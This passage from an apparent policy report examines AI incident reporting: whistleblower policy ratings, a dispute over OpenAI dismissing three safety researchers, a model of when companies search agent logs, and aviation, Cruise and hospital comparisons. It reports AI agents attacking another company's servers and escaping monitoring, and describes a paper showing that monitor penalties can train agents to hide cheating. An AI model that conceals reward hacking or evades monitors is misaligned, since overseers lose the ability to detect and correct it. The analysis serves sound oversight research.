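| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored well on letting people submit a report and promising not to punish them, but badly on what happens to the report afterwards, a difference that the overall averages hide. All eight companies scored zero on allowing appeals to an independent body or a board committee, monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation, protecting the staff who handle reports, and measuring whether the system works.

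The zeros for DeepSeek and Z.ai mean only that the institute found nothing to grade.

Some of the high marks are also hard to interpret. Google ranked first overall but scored only two out of ten for making its policy accessible, so many of its marks presumably depend on what it told the institute. AIWI mentions a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. Both results could be right if Google has one of the better policies in an industry where most are poor.

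OpenAI got full marks for protecting people who responsibly go to the media after other channels have failed. But the policy it adopted two months later counts media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days. Its current policy sets a target of less than seven days, but only for reports of misconduct.

AIWI asks the narrower question of how much outsiders can see. A company reaches level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, level 1 by publishing the policy and level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system performs. All six companies in its table (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) reach level 0, only OpenAI reaches level 1, and none reaches level 2. Anthropic has also published rules, but AIWI may consider them too narrow to count or may not have updated the table.

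AIWI says it doesn't rate the quality of a policy or how a company has treated whistleblowers, so a company could reach level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation.

Both organisations therefore grade documents. A good document is useful because an employee can quote it to a manager and a court can read it. But OpenAI had the second-highest overall score in the institute's table less than a year before it dismissed three safety researchers in disputed circumstances. Its score would have been the same whether or not the dismissals were fair.

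### What staff say

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier AI companies and found that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

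A former insider told AIWI that the company automatically informed managers when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, a manager would be informed even when an employee took the training to learn how to report that manager.

AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how many gave each answer. Because it exists to help whistleblowers, people who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to it. The findings are good evidence that some staff distrust their internal channels, but they don't show how common this is. Any large developer could find out in a week with an anonymous survey, if its staff believed the survey was anonymous.

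Whether employees are right to fear subtle consequences is hard to check, even with good data. Figures on retaliation claims cover people who think they can prove retaliation, but not an engineer who raises a concern, gets duller projects for a year and leaves.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the outside inquiry that OpenAI had invited. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

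OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter denying this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Under OpenAI's own policy, serious safety concerns go to the first two. Each also posted an account on X, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes all three accounts.

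Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied doing so and called the stated reason a pretext. His work involved talking with other companies about commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

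Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

In an account unrelated to METR, Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. As NPR and Forlini report her account, she explained why she could still open the inbox but not whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended.

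OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers had disclosed. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it added, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

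OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep advanced models monitorable, honour the commitment to host outside assessors, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers at other organisations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI responded that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

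Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The newspaper adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about its secrets.

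OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and co-wrote the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident with two others. If the chats took place during that inquiry, OpenAI could see them as an unofficial way around the limits it had agreed with the investigators, while the researchers could see them as normal conversation with a colleague in their field.

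### What would decide between the accounts

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, gave their handling of information as the reason, and has not published the details. They also agree that at least Balesni and Korbak talked to outside safety groups, and that at least some of this was part of their work. They disagree about whether the three shared anything confidential or broke clear rules, and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them.

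An employee may have broken a rule that the company enforces only against people it wants to get rid of. The most useful evidence would therefore be how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things, such as an engineer who discussed infrastructure with a supplier over Signal or an assistant who kept access to an inbox. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if those people kept their jobs after a warning, but the researchers' claim of a pretext would be hard to sustain if OpenAI dismissed them too.

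Anyone with access to the records should be able to answer some of the factual questions easily. Email logs would show when Wang last opened the executive's inbox, and the IT department should have a record of her request. Korbak must have had instructions, even if informal, for dealing with METR, and an investigator could compare them with what he sent. The date OpenAI opened its investigation would show whether the suspicion came before or after the three had annoyed somebody senior.

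The Signal messages may no longer exist. Their absence would prove little, because people use disappearing messages to guard against hackers as well as to hide things from an employer. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could be a real trade secret, or what an outside investigator needs to understand how an agent escaped.

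OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish its evidence. Publishing it would mean discussing named people's conduct, perhaps before a lawsuit, and describing the leaked secrets would disclose them again. But the company could show the evidence to someone independent, such as a retired judge, and publish only the conclusion. The researchers have invited OpenAI to put its concerns to them in writing, which would at least let them respond.

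Twenty House Democrats led by Representative Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The letter can't force OpenAI to answer. California's attorney general has more power and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, but that subpoena was for an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents.

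The researchers probably could not rely on whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knows of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He adds that this doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted rightly.

The dismissals are an imperfect test of internal channels, because there is no public sign that any of the three had filed a complaint through one. The dismissals may mainly affect the employees who remain. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, since employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules will avoid all of them. In the example of the twenty witnesses, if the dismissals cut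 each one's chance of reporting from 5% to 2%, the chance of at least one report would fall from about 64% to about 33%.

### Warnings that reached executives

The lawmakers' letter also contains more direct evidence about OpenAI's internal channels. It cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to meet the models' release dates. OpenAI's August reply to Casar's earlier questions did not mention these warnings.

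The employees seem to have had a point. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on the day of the lawmakers' letter that it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the intrusion more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors after learning what to look for, so the replay doesn't prove that better monitoring in the spring would have caught the agents. But 30 hours' warning would probably have been enough to stop them.

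This resembles OpenAI's decision not to report the ChatGPT user in Canada, and the alleged pressure on its staff to keep quiet about the German wiki. If these reports are right, the staff could easily reach someone senior but had no way to take the matter further once that person had decided. A better hotline would have changed little, but a right of appeal to a board committee might have helped. That right is one of the criteria on which every company scored zero.

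Three cases at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry. Journalists also hear much more about warnings that executives rejected than about those they accepted, because an employee whose manager agrees to fix a problem has no reason to contact a reporter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Some warnings from insiders don't involve a failed channel. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, announced his resignation. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave up his equity to leave, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

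Coxon, whom news outlets called a whistleblower, objected to the direction of the whole field and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He did not report a concealed incident. The Hugging Face intrusion contributed to his decision, but it was already public and had happened at a rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could have done little with such a complaint, because there was no hidden event to investigate and the company itself describes its technology as potentially catastrophic.

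Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him that AI could cause human extinction. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, or "pacing", a word Wang had coined. Staff at these companies seem to have considerable freedom to say that AI may be disastrous. They take a much greater risk if they tell an outsider how a particular test went wrong, although that information would be more useful to an official.

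Coxon got a lot of attention. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals included a select committee on AI, a mandatory "kill switch" and a pause on advanced AI. But congressional leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more sitting days before the election. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

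He also agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Dyck, Morse and Zingales's results for health care suggest that such rewards can expose more wrongdoing, but only when the wrongdoing breaks a law and leads to a fine.

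Coxon's influence is hard to separate from the other events of those weeks. Four days after his post, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, but Reuters had also published its story about the German wiki on 4 September. Coxon probably made politicians more willing to listen to the next insider, but he did not tell them about any incident they could investigate.

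### The figures that companies could publish

A company that wanted to show that its channel works could publish five things:

1. The number of reports, with safety concerns counted separately from complaints about pay, harassment or expenses. Among NAVEX's customers in 2023, the median was about 1.6 reports per 100 employees, which would mean about 80 a year at a company with 5,000 staff. A developer that received no safety reports in a year like 2026 should worry that its staff don't trust the channel.
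2. How long reporters waited for a first answer and for a decision. A median of ten days for expense fraud and four months for safety concerns would show which kind the company takes more seriously.
3. What happened as a result. The company could give the number of reports that it upheld, rejected or passed to the board, and the number that led it to change a test, a safeguard or a release date.
4. What happened to the people who reported. Retaliation claims are one measure, and another is how many reporters left within a year compared with similar colleagues. If 30 people raised safety concerns and six of them left, when three would be normal, the difference could be chance. Several years of such figures would be harder to explain away.
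5. The results of an anonymous survey asking staff whether they know how to report a concern and whether they would dare to.

Companies could manipulate some of these numbers, for instance by classing a difficult complaint as an ordinary research discussion so that it isn't counted. An internal auditor could check for this by picking a few concerns from staff messages and seeing whether they appear in the records. The auditor could also submit a realistic test report and time the response.

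Publishing whistleblowing statistics is not unusual outside the AI industry. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 companies in the Netherlands do so, mostly in their annual reports. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes figures on how well its channel works. Large developers in California must already give their directors a quarterly account of reports from covered employees, so these companies should have at least some of the numbers.

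From January 2027, SB 53 also requires California's attorney general to produce an annual anonymised summary of covered employees' reports to the state. The summary won't include reports that stayed inside the company. If the attorney general also recorded how many of the employees who reported to the state had tried an internal channel first, and what answer they received, the summary could provide the first official evidence of how often those channels fail.

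## Does forced disclosure make companies look less hard?

An honest account of an incident can help a company's engineers, but it can also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A law that makes companies give such accounts to outsiders therefore gives managers a reason to write less about the incidents they find, or to stop looking for them. There is good evidence from computer security that companies write less. The evidence that they look less hard is much thinner, although simple arithmetic shows why they might.

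### How lawyers change an investigation

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with outside experts a lawyer hires to help. Work-product protection exempts material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

Neither exception covers the underlying facts. If a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's server and the owner sues, the company will probably have to hand over the agent's transcripts. It may be able to withhold an engineer's analysis of why the monitor missed the intrusion, but only if the engineer wrote it mainly to help its lawyers.

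Companies therefore often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation to keep its findings out of court, but this doesn't always work. In 2019, a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the theft, and the security company Mandiant investigated under the lawyers' direction. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that it would have gone without such a report if nobody had sued. The court also counted it against the bank that managers and technical staff had received copies, which means that sharing a report with people who could learn from it can make it harder to keep out of court.

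*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers reacted, based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily, and one lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs".

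Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One explained that if an investigator suggests nine improvements and the client makes only three, the other six could be used against the client after the next breach. Many lawyers thought it was enough to pass on the advice orally, but investigators said it often got garbled. IT managers also had no document to show when they asked for money to fix the problem. Lawyers were most willing to allow a report when the company's defences had been good, so companies with the worst failures were probably less likely to have a written account of them.

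At an AI developer, the same habits would weaken internal oversight as well as outside scrutiny. If an investigator mentions six neglected fixes only in a phone call with a lawyer, a director can't ask about them, and an auditor a year later can't check whether engineers made them.

Lawyers have a reasonable defence of privilege. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's guide, argues that privilege is meant to allow candid analysis that nobody can later take out of context, not to hide bad facts. An engineer who writes "we knew this would happen" at three in the morning may mean only that a colleague once raised the possibility.

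The interviews can't show how common these practices are, and they concern companies that criminals had attacked. A developer whose own agent carried out the attack may have more to fear from a lawsuit, so its lawyers could be stricter. But lawyers don't always keep damaging details out of reports. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gave the dates of alerts that its staff had failed to act on.

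Schwarcz and colleagues found much less evidence that companies look less hard for security problems. Courts rarely let a company withhold the routine security tests and audits it ran before a breach, so fear of lawsuits should discourage these most. The interviews showed only limited signs of this, although several lawyers said part of their job was to prevent assessments that made a client look bad.

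### When does it pay to search the logs?

The law professor Jennifer Arlen described the underlying problem in 1994. A company that looks for wrongdoing by its own staff makes its own punishment more likely, so harsher penalties can lead it to look less. The same can happen with AI incidents. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search last year's logs for misbehaviour by its agents. All of these figures are illustrative:

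- A thorough search costs $1 million.
- There is a 50% chance that the logs contain one serious incident that nobody has noticed. A thorough search would find it.
- If the company finds the incident, it can fix the fault that caused it, which is worth $4 million to the company.
- Reporting the incident costs the company $10 million in lawsuits, fines and lost business.
- If the company doesn't report the incident, there is a 10% chance that outsiders discover it, which costs the company $30 million.

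With no duty to report, the company would do best to search, fix the fault and keep quiet. Its expected cost would be $0.5 million, compared with $1.5 million if it didn't search. If the law required it to report whatever it found, and it obeyed, the expected cost of searching would rise to $4 million, while not searching would still cost $1.5 million. A law-abiding company would therefore do better not to search, and the fault would remain.

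More generally, searching pays for a company that must report if

p × (B + qD − R) > C

where p is the chance that there is an incident to find, B the benefit of fixing the fault, q the chance that outsiders would discover the incident, D the cost if they did, R the cost of reporting it and C the cost of the search. Here the left side is 0.5 × (4 + 3 − 10), or −$1.5 million, which is well below the $1 million cost of the search.

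The table compares several ways governments can change this result. It also adds another option for the company, a token search that costs $100,000 and has only a 10% chance of finding an incident if one exists.

| Rules | Thorough search | Token search | No search | Cheapest for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $0.5m | $1.4m | $1.5m | Thorough search |
| Duty to report | $4m | $1.75m | $1.5m | No search |
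| Duty to report, with a safe harbour that cuts the cost of reporting to $4m | $1m | $1.45m | $1.5m | Thorough search |
| Duty to report, with a 40% chance of outside discovery | $4m | $5.8m | $6m | Thorough search |
| Duty to report and to monitor, with an expected fine of $3m for not searching | $4m | $1.75m | $4.5m | Token search |

A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for companies that promptly report their own failures. In this example, it must bring the cost of reporting below $5 million before a thorough search is better for the company than no search. A regulator can waive its fines but can't stop customers from leaving. If fines are only $3 million of the $10 million cost, waiving them leaves $7 million, which is still too high to change the company's decision.

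Raising the chance of outside discovery works once that chance passes about 27%. Better ways to trace an agent's actions to its owner, which GovAI recommends, would help raise it.

A duty to monitor, by itself, leads a company to run a token search. Somebody has to check the quality of the search, which is a good reason to combine the duty with independent audits.

The staff who run a search might also tell outsiders what they find. Suppose the company has no duty to report, but this risk raises the chance of discovery from 10% to 30% if the company finds the incident and keeps quiet. The expected cost of searching and keeping quiet would then be $3.5 million, and the company would again prefer not to search. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore discourage companies from searching, just as mandatory reporting could, unless it comes with something that makes searching worthwhile.

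These results depend heavily on the figures. If fixing the fault were worth more than $9 million, the company would search even with a duty to report and no safe harbour. Fixes may be worth that much more often as agents grow more capable and a repeat failure could do more damage. Managers may also want to prevent harm whatever it costs the company, and engineers need to watch their agents for ordinary technical reasons.

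Anthropic searched its transcripts in July 2026, just after an outsider had caught another developer's agents. That timing fits the model fairly well, but one case can't show whether Anthropic would have searched anyway.

### A model of AI agents, not of companies

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, November 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion, but about AI systems rather than companies. It models an agent in training that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that a task is impossible. A monitor withholds the reward when it catches the agent cheating.

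An agent earns more by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly if the lower chance of getting caught outweighs the reward it loses through concealment. For example, suppose the reward is 1, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and concealment always subtracts 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.10 on average, before any other deductions, and concealed cheating earns 0.65. On a task that the agent can't solve honestly, the penalty would train it to hide its cheating.

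This isn't evidence that fines make companies hide incidents. Unlike an AI system in training, a company has directors, lawyers and employees who may talk, and nobody adjusts it automatically after each reward. Even for AI systems, the evidence is mixed. Hochberg also analysed 266 published training runs in which models could pass the coding tests they were shown while failing others. Large gaps between results on the shown tests and the other tests were less common when penalties were higher.

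The paper is more useful for interpreting incident counts. If a developer penalises a model for whatever its monitor flags, the monitor may flag less while the misbehaviour continues. In one of Hochberg's simulations, the share of episodes that the training monitor flagged fell about tenfold, but an independent monitor flagged six times as many as the training monitor. Hochberg recommends that companies report which fix they applied and whether an independent monitor confirmed that it worked. OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something, because it worries about teaching models to hide misbehaviour.

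### Pilots who report to NASA

Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

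The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

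The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It can still act on a violation it discovers another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years. Even then, it may record the violation.

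The reports NASA receives can't show how often anything happens because, as with AI companies' voluntary disclosures, people choose whether to send them. NASA also doesn't investigate most of the events to check the details. Developers could therefore learn a lot from an AI version about how agents escape, but no one could use it to work out how many do.

US aircraft operators must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The confidential system is mostly for mistakes that only the crew would otherwise know about, so it is a better argument for handling near misses confidentially than for making all reporting voluntary.

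### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Crash reporting for automated cars is mandatory in the US. *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the driverless-car company Cruise, describes the rule as it stood in 2023. A company had to report specified crashes within a day of receiving notice of them and update the report on the tenth day. It had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, and each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation.

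The duty to report begins only when a company learns of a crash, so a company that collects less data has less to report. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes in NHTSA's first figures on driver-assistance systems, published in 2022. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent it data automatically, while some competitors learned of crashes mainly from customers. NHTSA warned that differences like this made the manufacturers hard to compare. A company that learns of more of its crashes can therefore look worse than one that learns of fewer, though the figures don't show that anyone stopped collecting data to avoid reports.

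Cruise's problem was different because the company knew what had happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Its report is attached to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanual Investigation Report* (2024). Staff were discussing the dragging in messages by 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met officials that day.

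In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, and waited for officials to ask about it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging instead. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the first report to NHTSA, which didn't mention it. The ten-day update also left it out, and there is no evidence that a lawyer checked the update. Cruise did not add the dragging to its reporting until 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

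Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, which makes it less likely that it was trying to hide the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies and did not interview any regulators. It also heard accounts of staff feeling relieved that state officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

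Prosecutors took a harsher view and criminally charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors will not pursue the charge if Cruise keeps to the agreement for three years. They credited the company for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and sharing some privileged documents. Waiving privilege can therefore help a company, at least once prosecutors are involved.

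NHTSA's civil penalty was $1.5 million. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The state regulator rejected calls for an independent investigation, and Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

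The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of that settlement. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise much more. California suspended its driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because officials believed it had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and cut its workforce by 24%. An AI developer needs no such permit to test an agent, so a regulator has less to threaten it with.

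The Cruise case gives little support to the idea that mandatory reporting makes companies look less hard. Cruise's engineers worked out what the car had done within hours, despite the reporting rule. But the case also shows that a company can give a misleading account even when a rule requires a complete one. A pedestrian, witnesses and a video helped officials discover what Cruise had left out. Without such evidence, an incomplete account of what an AI agent did inside a test might go unchallenged.

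### What hospitals fail to notice

Like AI developers, hospitals make many errors that are visible only in their own records. In two reports in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared what reviewers found in Medicare patients' records with what hospitals had reported. Hospitals' internal incident systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. About 12% of harmful events met a state's criteria for mandatory reporting, but hospitals had reported only about 1% of all harmful events to the states.

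Most of the events that hospitals should have reported to a state but didn't were also missing from the hospitals' internal systems. The inspector general concluded that hospitals had more likely failed to identify these events than concealed ones they knew about. A review from 2000, which Hochberg cites, estimated that 50% to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

These studies don't compare mandatory with confidential reporting, so they can't show whether a duty to report makes hospitals less attentive. Staff also missed many events that no state required them to report, which suggests fear of regulators wasn't the main cause. Reviewers who read the records found far more events than staff reported under any system, and this is the better lesson for AI. AI developers can do such reviews more easily than hospitals because software can scan millions of transcripts.

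### Few companies and no NASA

AI developers have some of the same problems that confidential reporting solved in aviation. An engineer who switched off the wrong monitor may be as reluctant to admit it as a pilot who misread an altitude, and both know things that would help their colleagues elsewhere. But several features of the AI industry would make aviation's system hard to copy.

The most obvious difficulty in applying NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots to AI is that there are very few frontier developers. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot among many thousands of others, but a report that 700 agents attacked another company during a test would identify the developer even with all names removed. A confidential reporting system for AI would have to publish less detail, wait longer before publishing, or combine several incidents into one warning.

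AI also lacks a recipient that developers clearly trust and that can't punish them. Hoefer notes that the federal guide on control incidents offers channels to NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST might be able to fill NASA's role, because it doesn't regulate AI developers, but it would need enough independence to withhold reports from the agencies that investigate developers. Hochberg doubts that any existing body has both the access and the mandate to receive reports from every developer about every kind of incident.

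Finally, outsiders are much less likely to see an AI incident than an aviation one. Passengers and a control tower can see a plane land on the wrong runway, but when an agent deceives its tester, the only evidence may be in a log that nobody has opened. This makes q small in the log search example, and a small q is what lets a company do better by not looking. A voluntary system like NASA's also assumes that somebody noticed the mistake, so it would help with the logs only if the company had a separate reason to search them.

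### For and against safe harbours

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports, and there is some evidence that they work. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine when a company finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that companies were more likely to disclose their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for doing so, and if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. This fits the log-search example, where either a safe harbour or a higher chance of discovery makes searching worthwhile. But the study measured only how often companies disclosed violations, so it doesn't show whether they looked harder for them.

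The main argument for a safe harbour is that it costs the government little, because the fines a regulator gives up are mostly for incidents it would never have heard of. In return, the regulator learns about faults that other developers may share. A safe harbour also helps a company's safety team, who can tell a reluctant executive that reporting early will cost less than reporting late.

The main argument against waiving penalties for companies that disclose violations is that they can use disclosure as an amnesty. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had been flying 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. The FAA had a programme that spared airlines from fines if they disclosed a violation and stopped it immediately. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though Southwest kept flying the aircraft for about 1,450 more flights. The arrangement ended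 only after two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest paid $7.5 million in 2009.

A generous safe harbour could also make companies less careful. If a developer faces no consequences for incidents it reports, it has less reason to spend money on preventing them. People harmed by an AI agent may also lose their best evidence, or their right to sue, under a deal that the company and a regulator made without consulting them.

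A well-designed rule could avoid most of this. The regulator would waive its own penalties if the company reported promptly, warned the people affected, kept the logs and fixed the fault, but victims could still sue. A company would not qualify if it already knew that an outsider or an employee had reported the incident, or if it had kept running the system after finding the fault, as Southwest kept flying its aircraft.

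Such a rule would not reduce the cost of lawsuits, which may be the larger deterrent. Schwarcz and colleagues would reduce it by protecting a company's analysis of an incident, whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence about what happened. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains that the protection would not cover security measures taken before the incident. An AI developer's engineers could then write down why a monitor had failed and send the analysis to the board without creating evidence for a plaintiff. The plaintiff would still get the transcripts and any earlier warnings that the monitor was inadequate.

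Legislators could make a smaller change immediately by letting companies keep privilege over information they include in required reports. The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure does this. Without such a rule, courts disagree about whether showing a privileged document to a regulator lets private plaintiffs obtain it too. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff who sues the developer can ask for its documents in the lawsuit.
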